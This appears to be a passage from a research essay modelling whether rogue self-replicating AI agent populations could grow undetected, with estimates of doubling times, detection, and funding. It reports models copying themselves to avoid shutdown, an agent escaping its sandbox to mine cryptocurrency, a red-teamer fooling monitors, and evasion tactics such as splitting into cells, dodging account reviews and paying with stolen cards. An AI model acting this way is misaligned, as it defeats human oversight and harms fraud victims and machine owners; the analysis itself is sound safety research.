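Some of the abilities the scenario requires existed by the summer of 2026. Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and colleagues tested 32 AI models in a laboratory and found that 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). In a rogue population, each copy would also have to find the means to keep running. In October 2026, Hetzscholdt's *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* still described fully independent replication as unproven.

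By early December 2026 nobody had publicly reported a self-sustaining population of any size. This is strong evidence against the scenario as Ånestrand wrote it, in which about 3,000 of the 100,000 agents have openly destructive goals and some attack power grids and water treatment plants. If such a population had a 90% chance of making the news, the lack of reports would cut the odds that it exists by 90%. A hundred instances quietly doing odd jobs online might have only a 5% chance of making the news, in which case the lack of reports would cut the odds by only 5%. Both probabilities are invented, but the gap between them is realistic.

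Reports also lag behind events. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for each other on a public wiki in May, but outsiders found them only in late August, and OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it, according to 凤凰网's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026). If news of a rogue population took three months to come out, a lack of reports in early December would be evidence only about its size in early September. With a doubling time of eight days, a population of about 40 instances in September could have grown to 100,000 by December. With a doubling time of 45 days, it would have needed about 25,000 instances in September, and a population that large is much less likely to have gone unreported.

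## The case that growth would expose the population or keep it small

Some researchers who take rogue agents seriously think a population large enough to matter would attract attention long before it showed up in world totals of computing use. If they are right, the lack of reports by December 2026 would suggest that no large population exists. Others expect a population to survive but stay small. There would then be little to report, so the lack of reports would not rule out such a population.

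### Why size might give the population away

Segerie's 2024 post about self-funding agents drew a long discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, raised the main objection in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*. He argued that rogue agents would have to work at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. Once they were spending large sums, they would also have to fool the police.

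Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that the agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, an advantage no human organisation had ever had. Ngo answered, "The more labor they have, the more detectable they are". He thought it would be hard to stop the agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing.

Segerie doubted that people would try to stop rogue agents, since rules against them would also hinder ordinary AI development. Ngo thought this depended on scale, because agents using millions of dollars of computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, and the authorities would have many ways to detect and suppress it.

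A population would reach that scale fairly early. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 million a year rents 46 chips and $10 million rents 457, so a population that started on one chip would get there in 5.5 to 8.8 doublings. It would need 15.6 doublings to reach 0.1% of the world's chips in December 2026. If Ngo is right, someone would notice the population seven to ten doublings before it reached that share, which is about two months if it doubles every week and about two years if it doubles every three months.

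The agents would also leave more evidence as their population grew. Suppose they paid for rented chips by defrauding people of $5,000 each. They would need 200 victims a year to run 46 chips, and about 220,000 to run 50,000. If they kept every account below 100 chips to avoid a review, 50,000 chips would take more than 500 accounts, each with its own name and means of payment.

### Someone has to connect the signs

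Ngo's argument works only if somebody connects the separate detections and sees that they belong to one population.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. If a population has doubled steadily every T days and now has N instances, its instances have together run for about NT ÷ ln 2 days since onset. Suppose that someone detects each instance with probability p on any given day, and that a fraction c of detections leads an investigator to the rest of the population. The expected number of times this has happened so far is

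pcNT ÷ ln 2.

The table gives the population size at which this number reaches one, and how long a population starting from one instance takes to reach that size. The doubling times of 8 and 45 days come from the analysis of Ånestrand's scenario. The value of p, one in a thousand, is invented.

| Detections that lead to the rest of the population | Size and time, doubling every 8 days | Size and time, doubling every 45 days |
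| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 87 instances, 7 weeks | 15 instances, 6 months |
| 1 in 100 | 8,700 instances, 3.5 months | 1,500 instances, 16 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 870,000 instances, 5 months | 150,000 instances, 25 months |

A slow-growing population is recognized later than a fast-growing one but at a smaller size, because its instances have spent longer exposed to detection. If only one detection in 10,000 leads investigators to recognize the population, the faster-growing one has reached 870,000 instances by then. At one chip per instance, that would be 1.7% of the world's stock of chips, so figures for total computing use might reveal the population as soon as investigators did.

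The signs could also increase more slowly than the population. For example, 48 agents that share a chip may need only one account. In the same discussion, collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, METR's Hjalmar Wijk suggested that agents might operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements. If 1,000 chips were split among 100 cells, each cell would spend only about $219,000 a year, well below the millions of dollars Ngo had in mind. An investigator who closed one cell would remove 1% of the population, and the remaining agents would replace that loss in less than a day even if their numbers took 45 days to double.

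Cells that run the same model will probably make some of the same mistakes, so an investigator who has seen one may recognise others. Wijk also thought that running such cells would take real skill in security. If tests clearly showed that a model lacked this skill, he thought this was a fairly strong argument that it could not be a threat as an independent rogue agent.

### Why a company can search its own systems more easily

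According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small deployment without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active company investigation.

In a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, METR researcher David Rein played the part of a rogue Claude, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). He found gaps that might have let a model start running roughly one copy of a frontier model unnoticed. To achieve much, though, the model would have to take many actions, and Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks.

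The company has several advantages in such a search. Its investigators can compare cloud logs, billing records, network traffic and the agents' transcripts, all of which a rogue agent would have to keep consistent. They can also ask staff which jobs they meant to run, and treat any job that no employee can explain as suspicious. The company can also read what its models write while they plan. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes.

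A cloud provider has little of this. Its customers run whatever they like, and any paid-up account looks authorised to the provider. The provider normally cannot read the agents' reasoning if they run their own copy of an open-weight model, and it has no access to their accounts with its competitors. A company that suspects a rogue deployment can also stop its own jobs while it investigates, but a provider would lose business by stopping its customers' jobs.

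METR's finding is therefore good evidence about a population inside one company that is already looking for it, but much weaker evidence about one spread across the world's clouds. The finding is also becoming dated, because *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers only 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected harder-to-remove rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the months that followed.

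### Why the population might survive but stay small

Wijk agreed with Ngo that rogue agents would struggle to compete with legitimate users of computing, but thought that shutting them all down might be quite hard. Many sellers barely check who is buying or renting their chips. Agents could also recruit people to buy chips in shops, take delivery of online orders or set up fake AI start-ups. Greenblatt similarly worried that closing the legal market would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents a server with eight H100s. Another participant in the discussion had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

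Even so, Wijk considered it "certainly possible" to limit the agents' scale. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply of GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, and that the agents' position would worsen as people handled newer and better chips with more care. He did not claim that the agents could get 5% of all GPUs.

Even a 5% share of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalent chips would be 2.5 million, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A population that started on one chip would need 21 doublings to reach that size. To go unnoticed in the totals, it would have to stop growing much sooner, probably below 50,000 chips, or 0.1% of the stock.

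Competition from legitimate businesses is one reason the population might stay small. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 post, imagines open-weight agents that earn slightly more than their computing costs, so people start huge numbers of them. The post gives something like this a 35% chance within a few years. A commenter objected that such agents would have to compete with agents owned by companies, which get their computing, storage and electricity more cheaply and could start another agent for less than a lone agent would pay to keep running.

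At the prices used earlier, a large customer pays $2.00 for an hour on an H100 and a rogue agent pays $2.50. Competition might push the value of an hour's work down to $2.20, in which case the large customer would make 20 cents an hour and the rogue agent would lose 30 cents. The commenter argued that turning to crime might not help either, because drug cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could run their own agents with the same advantages of scale.

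Some evidence suggests that agents were bad at earning money in the spring of 2026. 80,000 Hours reports that in one METR test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs. The result is weak evidence about the more capable models available by December, and an agent that can steal money does not need to be good at business.

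### What could hold it at a small size

A price disadvantage better explains why there would be no rogue population than why there would be a small, lasting one. A population dies out if every agent loses 30 cents an hour and keeps growing if every agent makes 30 cents an hour. To level off at a small size, it needs an obstacle that gets worse as it grows, so that fewer agents are added or more are lost until the two rates are equal.

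The price of chips is unlikely to be such an obstacle while the population is small. Buying 50,000 chips would take little more than half of what the industry adds in a day, so the agents' demand would hardly raise the price. Other customers could raise it, but the increase per chip would be the same for ten rogue agents as for ten thousand.

A shortage of suitable work is a more convincing obstacle. Suppose that clients who ask no questions about identity spend $50 million a year on jobs that agents can do, and that rogue agents win all of it. That income would rent about 2,300 chips, so growth from one chip would stop after 11 doublings. The $50 million is an invented figure, but twice as much would allow only one more doubling. Police attention might limit growth in a similar way if the authorities ignored a few small frauds but formed a dedicated team once there were thousands.

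Hacked machines would weaken the arguments from price and scarce work, because agents that steal computing do not need to earn money to rent it. In the discussion of Segerie's post, Donald Hobson suggested that rogue agents good at hacking could end up with more computing than the AI companies. One commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* thought that running open-weight models on hacked machines would shift the balance towards the agents, and predicted the first self-replicating worm of this kind outside a laboratory by July 2027.

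The same commenter expected an equilibrium, though, since too many agents would deprive one another of resources. Agents may also have trouble keeping good machines, because the owner of a chip that rents for $2.50 an hour has a reason to notice when somebody else is using it. Owners of home computers are less likely to notice, but those machines can generally run only smaller models.

If growth does stop at around 2,300 chips, the population would occupy about 0.005% of the world's stock, and that share would fall by more than half within a year as the stock grew. Figures for total computing use would never reveal it, and would look normal for years whether or not the agents existed. Yet at 48 agents per chip, the population would have about 110,000 members, enough to do considerable harm to the people they defrauded.

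### Where the views part

Épiphanie Gedeon, who wrote the 2024 post with Segerie, thought the disagreement turned mainly on whether rogue agents would level off or grow exponentially in their abilities and ambitions, and on how long a takeover would take. Similar questions divide people over the number of instances, along with a disagreement about detection:

- The length of a doubling. A population that started on one chip and doubled every week would be spending $10 million a year on computing after two months, perhaps before an investigation had got anywhere. If it doubles every three months, investigators have more than two years.
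- The growth law, meaning how the rate of growth changes with size. Those who fear a long unseen explosion need additions to stay ahead of losses for fifteen doublings or more. Those who expect a small, lasting population need the gap to close well before that.
- The power of detection. Ngo's view requires people to catch individual instances and also to work out that they belong together. If they catch many but rarely connect them, the population could grow very large before anyone recognised it.

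## How long one doubling would take

To add another instance, an agent must either find a machine it can break into or save up the money to rent one, then copy the model and its software to it and get them running. A population usually gets its machines in only one of these ways, so its doubling time depends on how long that takes and how long copying takes. If saving up the rent takes a month and copying takes an hour, the population doubles in about a month, or longer if it loses instances.

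### Copying the model to a new machine

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports copying experiments by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In each run, researchers gave an agent on one server a single instruction to break into a second server and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a success only if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

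| Model that did the copying | Successes, leaving out refusals | Success rate | Doubling time if an attempt takes 54 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 1.9 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 3.3 hours |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | does not copy itself |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | does not copy itself |

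The 54 minutes come from a separate test, in which the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine in Canada, with three target machines in the United States, Finland and India. The agent copied itself to the first target, from there to the second, and from there to the third. All three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The last column shows the doubling time from the growth equation, assuming no losses and one new instance per success, which is 0.693 × the length of an attempt ÷ the success rate.

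These doubling times are a minimum, because Palisade made the task much easier than it would be outside a laboratory. It planted a simple weakness in every target and installed none of the defences a real company would have. It also specified in the prompt which machine the agent should attack, and that machine always had a suitable AI chip. Palisade ended the chain after three hops, so it did not test how long a population could keep going.

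A chain also grows more slowly than a population that branches. Each copy in Palisade's chain attacked one target, so three hops turned one working copy into four. If every existing copy had succeeded again at each hop, the population would have doubled each time, reaching eight copies and requiring seven targets. A copy that made only one attempt, with a one-in-three chance of success, would leave a third of a successor on average. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, explains that a lineage eventually dies out if its members average fewer than one successor each. To avoid dying out, the copies would therefore need to average more than three attempts each before somebody shut them down.

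Refusals slowed the copying as well. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs against the first target. Against the third, it refused in most of its 421 runs and produced only six working copies. If each of those 421 runs had taken 54 minutes, the doubling time would be about 44 hours. That is probably an overestimate, because refusals take little time and people can retrain a model not to refuse.

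Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is a poor guide to how fast a population would grow, because the new instances run Qwen. One Opus agent could add Qwen agents quickly, but those agents would then add others at Qwen's rate. The 81% is more useful as a sign of progress, since Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in only 6% of runs. Open-weight models may improve similarly, but this would speed up growth only modestly on easy targets. Raising the success rate from 33% to 100% would cut the doubling time from 1.9 hours to about 40 minutes. Better models would matter more on difficult targets, where the Qwen models might never succeed.

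Larger models take longer to copy. The files for Qwen3.5-122B total about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. A five-terabyte model would take 11 hours on the same connection, so even copying a model that large would delay a doubling by less than a day.

### Breaking in takes longer than copying

A University of Toronto experiment came closer to a branching population. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip to choose its attacks. The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, for seven days each time. It spread to 20.4 machines on average and took about five days to reach half the network.

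The worm spread from one machine to 16 in five days. Its growth was close to linear at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets, so the doubling time kept getting longer. At a steady three machines a day, going from one machine to two takes eight hours, but going from eight to 16 takes two and two-thirds days. If the growth had been exponential, the number of machines would have doubled every 30 hours.

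One possible reason is that extra agents did not add thinking capacity. All the agents in the main experiment shared one pool of chips, whether or not they had captured a machine that was supposed to have a chip. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may also have sped up the early spread, because a worm starting with one chip could have been short of capacity. In a separate test with real chips attached, 22 of 32 attempts to set up both the model and a new agent succeeded.

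Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with AI chips. Agents on the other 28 sent their questions to one of those five. A population like this can add agents much faster than it adds chips, at least until its chips are fully occupied.

Most of the delay came from the attacks. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and 44% of attempts to gain full control of a machine succeeded. Once the worm had control, it started a new agent 88% of the time. Faster chips and better models would shorten the attacks, but the test also left out obstacles that would lengthen them. Every machine had at least one known weakness and could be reached from every other, and the researchers had installed no antivirus software or active firewalls.

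### Copying onto cheap devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices without data-centre chips, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. They expect such a population to grow slowly, with a "doubling time of days".

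The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the main tests. The researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. In a separate test, they used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model they tested that completed the whole copying process, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

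GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The devices had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed neither self-replication nor hacking. His objection is fair when it comes to growth rates. The tests showed that a model could run slowly on cheap devices and that a much larger model could direct the copying, but no single system did both.

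The measured speed makes a doubling time of days believable. At 0.39 tokens a second, the 15 boxes produce about 34,000 tokens a day. Suppose that breaking into one new device takes 300 model calls, in line with the hundreds the Toronto worm needed, and that each call produces 500 tokens. That break-in would take four and a half days. But a second instance needs 15 boxes. If the same attack worked on all of them, the population might double in about five days. If the agent had to work out each attack separately, one doubling would take more than two months.

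If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. That would remove the need for a separate server, but not the delay from running on such slow hardware.

### Finding machines to break into

Older worms show how quickly a program can spread when many machines share a weakness. In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002, *Code-Red*). Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, put Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes. They found that the Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds in its first minute. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

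Both worms tried internet addresses at random. Early on, almost every vulnerable machine they found was still uninfected. As the worms spread, more and more of their attempts reached machines that they had already infected, and growth slowed. If H machines are vulnerable and I of them are infected, the number of infected machines grows as

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/H),

where r is the initial growth rate. Growth is nearly exponential while I is small and stops when I reaches H. Slammer also ran into a second obstacle within about three minutes, when its own traffic began to overload parts of the network.

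The number of vulnerable machines affects the speed as well as the final size. If a worm tries s addresses a second from each infected machine, and there are about 4.3 billion addresses, then

r = s × H ÷ 4.3 billion.

A worm that searches at the same pace takes ten times as long to double if there are a tenth as many vulnerable machines. The table scales the measured doubling times accordingly.

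| Machines the worm could infect | Doubling time at Code Red's search speed | Doubling time at Slammer's search speed | Doublings from one machine to all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 2.2 hours | 6 seconds | 16.6 |
| 10,000 | 22 hours | 1 minute | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 9 days | 11 minutes | 10.0 |
| 100 | 92 days | 1.8 hours | 6.6 |

An AI agent that needs a data-centre chip has far fewer possible hosts than the worms Code Red and Slammer had. Those worms could run on ordinary servers with particular Microsoft software, and Slammer's whole program fitted into a single small message. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on an Nvidia A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Only a small fraction of the servers that outsiders can reach over the internet have suitable chips, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies the search for exploitable ones as probably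 the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. The number of possible hosts will grow as capable models become small enough to run on home computers.

The table may still give the wrong idea of what would slow an agent down. A program searching at Slammer's speed could quickly find even 1,000 vulnerable machines, but an agent that adapts its attack to each server has to spend time on every server it tries, including those it fails to enter.

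Palisade's results give a rough idea of how much those failures would slow growth. Qwen3.6-27B would double every 1.9 hours if every server were as easy as the planted targets. If only one server in ten were that easy, and the agent spent just as long on the others, the doubling time would be 19 hours. At one in 100 it would be about eight days, and at one in 1,000 about 11 weeks. The doubling time would be shorter if the agent quickly recognised hopeless targets, and might be longer if it had to look for each server among millions of machines without AI chips.

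The supply of vulnerable servers would also run out. If the agents could break into 1,000 suitable servers, growth by hacking would end after at most ten doublings, however fast they searched. They would then have to find new weaknesses, wait for new servers or start paying for chips.

### Paying for a new instance

An agent that rents its machines has a much larger supply of chips, but it has to save money before it can add another instance. Let e be what an instance earns per hour, c what it costs to run per hour and K the money needed up front to start a new one. If a population of N instances saves its entire surplus, it collects N(e − c) dollars an hour, and every K dollars pays for one more instance. The population therefore grows as

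dN/dt = N(e − c) ÷ K,

and its doubling time is

T = 0.693 × K ÷ (e − c).

T is in hours if K is in dollars and e and c are in dollars per hour. The formula leaves out losses and applies only if e is larger than c.

At the rental price used earlier, c is $2.50 an hour. K is about $1,825 if the provider requires a month's rent in advance, and $60 if it requires only a day's. This payment works like a deposit, because a new instance can run on the prepaid time but must set aside $2.50 an hour to renew when that time runs out.

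| Surplus per instance | Earnings needed per hour | Doubling time, a month paid in advance | Doubling time, a day paid in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 an hour | $2.60 | 17 months | 17 days |
| $1 an hour | $3.50 | 53 days | 1.7 days |
| $10 an hour | $12.50 | 5 days | 4 hours |

Raising an instance's earnings by 35%, from $2.60 to $3.50 an hour, makes its surplus ten times as large, so the population doubles ten times as fast. The billing terms matter even more, since paying by the day instead of by the month divides the doubling time by 30.

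For very small populations, the formula slightly underestimates the doubling time because an agent cannot rent a fraction of a chip. With a $1 surplus, a single instance would need 76 days to save $1,825, rather than the 53 the formula gives. Once dozens of instances pool their money, new ones can start almost continuously, and the formula becomes accurate.

It also assumes that each instance needs its own chip. If 48 agents can share one, a single agent's population can double about five and a half times before it has to pay for a second chip. After that, it needs another chip for every 48 agents it adds, and the surplus from each chip is its agents' combined earnings minus its rent. If each agent earned only eight cents an hour, that surplus would be about $1.34 an hour, and the population would double every 39 days if the agents paid by the month.

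The formula also gives the hourly surplus each instance would need in Ånestrand's scenario if agents had to fund themselves from their earnings. To double every eight days, an instance would need about $6.60 an hour if it paid a month in advance, or 22 cents if it paid a day in advance. To double every 45 days, it would need $1.17 or four cents, respectively.

The upfront cost may include more than rent. An agent that cannot pass an identity check might have to pay a person to open an account for it. If this cost $500 per instance, K would rise from $60 to $560, and with a $1 surplus the doubling time would go from under two days to 16. An agent with a stolen credit card could have almost no upfront cost, at least until the card's owner or the bank noticed.

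### What agents earn without help

Even the $1 surplus depends on a fairly steady income. An instance earning $3.50 an hour around the clock would make about $30,700 a year, so a population of 1,000 would need almost $31 million a year from clients or victims.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested many of the necessary skills separately in RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. It concluded that the five leading models it tested were not yet a credible threat. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine groups. A model can meet the standard by succeeding in only about 7% of attempts, so a task that takes an hour might need 15 hours of attempts.

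The models were better at spending money than at earning it. The AI Security Institute reported that they could rent suitable machines from cloud providers and handle cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but failed the identity check completely. Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones, and the models are old as of December 2026, but the results still show that skill at installing software does not guarantee an income.

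METR's test is more direct evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four runs, while an agent that earned $3.50 an hour would have made $336 in each four-day run. Four runs are too few to rule out income from occasional large payments, but the test gives no reason to assume any surplus. The agent's starting budget of $5,000 would rent one chip for 83 days, so a donor or a single theft could keep an agent running long enough to try many ways of making money.

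An agent that uses other people's chips has an easier task. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an experimental agent that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, as scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025. Such an agent pays no rent, so it could save everything it earns. Even at ten cents an hour, it could pay for a day on a rented chip after 25 days. Keeping that chip would cost $2.50 an hour, so a small income from mining could cover starting new instances but not keeping them running.

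### A range for each limit

The ranges below come from the measurements and assumptions above, before any losses. They are not confidence intervals.

| What sets the pace | Range for one doubling | How good the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying to a machine with a suitable chip | 1 hour to 2 days | Good for laboratory conditions, with many runs on planted, undefended targets |
| Copying across cheap devices | 5 days to 2 months | Weak, because only the model's speed comes from a measurement and the rest is extrapolation |
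| Breaking into machines on one network | 8 hours to 3 days, getting longer as the worm spreads | Moderate, with 15 runs, but no defences and only 33 machines |
| Finding and breaking into servers with AI chips | 19 hours to 11 weeks | Weak, because it assumes that between one server in ten and one in 1,000 is an easy target |
| Paying for chips | 2 days to 2 months, or no growth | Sound arithmetic, but little evidence that agents can earn the assumed $1 surplus |

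Copying speed is the best-measured limit on how fast a population could double, but it is the least likely to be the bottleneck. Doubling every few hours would require a large supply of poorly defended servers with AI chips, or a way to rent chips almost free. Without either, a population that manages to grow at all would more plausibly take several days to two months to double. Doubling in several days would require either daily billing and a steady surplus, or about one easy target in every hundred servers.

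## Whether growth can start from one copy and when it would slow

The ranges for one doubling leave out losses, and the counts of doublings assume a steady pace from the first instance to the last. These simplifications don't hold for very small or very large populations, because a single instance may fail before it adds another, and a very large population eventually runs short of machines or money.

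### Growth when instances act alone

In Crawley and Tanaka's simplest model, where instances act alone, the doubling time depends on the length of an attempt (τ), its chance of success (q), the number of instances that a success adds (κ) and the fraction of the population lost per attempt period (μ):

T = 0.693 × τ ÷ (κq − μ).

Suppose an attempt takes one day, a success adds two instances, and 33% of attempts succeed, about the rate of Palisade's best self-copying model on planted targets. The table shows how growth depends on losses. The third column gives the time for 15.6 doublings, enough to take a population from one chip to 0.1% of the world's stock.

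| Instances that drop out each day | Doubling time | Time for 15.6 doublings | Total dropped out by the time 1,000 are running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 days | 19 days | 180 |
| 30% | 1.9 days | 30 days | 830 |
| 50% | 4.3 days | 10 weeks | 3,100 |
| 60% | 11.6 days | 6 months | 10,000 |
| 65% | 69 days | 3 years | 65,000 |
| 70% | none, halves every 17 days | never | does not apply |

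Raising losses from 10% to 60% a day delays the population's growth by more than five months, even if nobody knows the population exists. A bank adds to the delay when it blocks a stolen card, and so does an owner who wipes a slow machine. Stopping individual instances therefore slows growth from the first day, long before anyone could detect the population from the totals.

The last column matters for recognition because a population whose growth is slowed by losses leaves a lot of evidence. At 60% a day, about ten instances have dropped out for every one still running. Some of them will have run out of money and left little evidence, but a population that grows slowly because agents need weeks to save up the rent would leave far fewer closed accounts.

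A modest improvement in the agents can undo the defenders' work. With losses at 60%, raising the success rate from 33% to 40% cuts the doubling time from 11.6 days to 3.5. The population grows as long as the success rate, q, exceeds μ ÷ κ, which is 30% here. This threshold does not depend on population size, so if one instance cannot replace itself on average, a million working separately will not grow either.

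### When cooperation creates a minimum size

Agents that share what they learn may do better in large groups. In Crawley and Tanaka's second model, all N instances work on one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets every instance add κ more, so the population changes as

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

To work out how p depends on N, they treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step into the tree multiplies the number of paths by a fixed factor, so the cost of searching rises exponentially with depth. They assume that each step deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases still unsolved, and that N agents do N times the work of one. The result is

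p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N ÷ N_ref)^(−β),

where N_ref is a group size that somebody has tested, p_ref is the success rate at that size, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Every doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, 2^(−β).

The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ ÷ κ, or p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − p_crit))^(1/β).

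In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time but need to succeed 20% of the time to break even. With β at 0.035, each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by only 2.4%, so the group must double nearly five times, to about 463 agents, before its failure rate falls from 90% to 80%. The laboratory would see its 16 agents decline and might conclude that the model was safe, although a group of 500 would grow. Ecologists call it a strong Allee effect when a population shrinks below a certain size and grows above it. The name comes from Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

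The figure of 463 is illustrative because Crawley and Tanaka chose the inputs, and they do not claim to know whether any existing group of agents is near such a threshold. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. Fitting Crawley and Tanaka's curve to those results gives values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model does. In the example, these values give critical populations from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses only three points, and the test does not ask agents to increase their own numbers.

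The critical population is also very sensitive to losses. If the loss rate rises by a quarter, so that the agents need a 25% success rate, the critical population rises from 463 to about 2,900. If the loss rate rises by half, it reaches about 21,000. Better agents would lower it. A 15% success rate among 16 agents would imply a critical population of only 90.

The most doubtful assumption is that a successful joint attempt adds instances in proportion to the size of the group. This makes sense if the agents find a flaw that opens thousands of machines, or a way past one provider's identity checks that they can all use. It makes much less sense if they break into one company with 100 suitable machines. If each success added 100 instances regardless of group size, and 40% of the population dropped out each period, losses would exceed additions in any population above 250, and there would be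 no takeoff.

Crawley and Tanaka also vary how well the agents share work. If extra agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical population rises to 1,714. If a shared bottleneck limits useful work, it is about 550. If crowding makes a large group less effective than a medium-sized one, the population grows only when it is between 761 and 2,610, and would settle at 2,610. At one chip each, that many instances would use about 0.005% of the world's stock of chips. Agents could avoid this ceiling by splitting into independent groups or leaving some members idle.

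Cadotte finds a threshold in a different model, in which two kinds of agents help each other multiply. One kind might supply stolen credentials and the other computing capacity. In simulations that started with 256 agents of each kind present, either kind alone shrank to about eight after 12 generations. When both were present, both grew in all 32 runs, to about 5,000 each. Growth required at least 128 of the partner kind on average, though this number also follows from inputs that Cadotte chose.

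### Starting from a swarm

If a population must reach a critical size of 463 instances to sustain its growth, a single instance cannot reach that size by copying itself. The first nine doublings would have to come from another source, such as a company that started hundreds of agents for its own purposes. The population would then need only about seven more doublings to reach 50,000 instances, which at one chip each would use 0.1% of the world's stock of chips.

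The next table continues the example with daily attempts, two new instances per existing one after a success, and losses of 40% a day. These rates are invented, but they keep the break-even success rate at 20%.

| Instances at onset | Doublings to 50,000 | Time to 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | population shrinks | never |
| 500 | 6.6 | 75 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 33 days |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 8 days |

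Growth speeds up as the population gets larger. A population of 500 agents takes 41 days to double, while one of 50,000 takes under three days. Anyone who extrapolated from the early pace would greatly overestimate the time they had to respond.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board. That swarm was large enough to start this process, although nobody has measured the critical population for such agents. The company running a swarm is also much more likely to notice several hundred agents at the start than a cloud provider is to notice one.

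A critical population would make partial removal more useful. If instances grow independently, removing 60% of them sets the population back 1.3 doublings, and it then recovers. In the cooperative example, removing 60% of 1,000 instances leaves 400, and the population then declines. A critical population would also make hiding harder. Wijk's isolated cells protect the other agents when an investigator finds one cell, but 10,000 agents split into 100 cells that share nothing would have only 100 agents per cell, too few to grow.

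Repeated escapes could still keep a small population going. In another of Cadotte's models, each unauthorized agent leaves fewer than one successor on average, but authorized agents keep producing new unauthorized ones. If each unauthorized agent leaves 0.75 successors per generation and ten more escape each generation, their number levels off at 40. If the authorized fleet grows, the unauthorized population eventually grows at the same rate. With a fleet that doubled every nine months, the unauthorized population would therefore grow about as fast as the world's computing, and its share of that computing would stay about level.

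### Dying out by chance

The growth equations describe averages, and a population that starts from one copy can easily die out by chance. Let R be the average number of instances that one instance adds before it drops out. In the model without cooperation, R is κq ÷ μ. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* (Breban and Schneider, 2024) cites a result by the statistician David Kendall that an outbreak starting from one case dies out with probability 1/R if R is above one.

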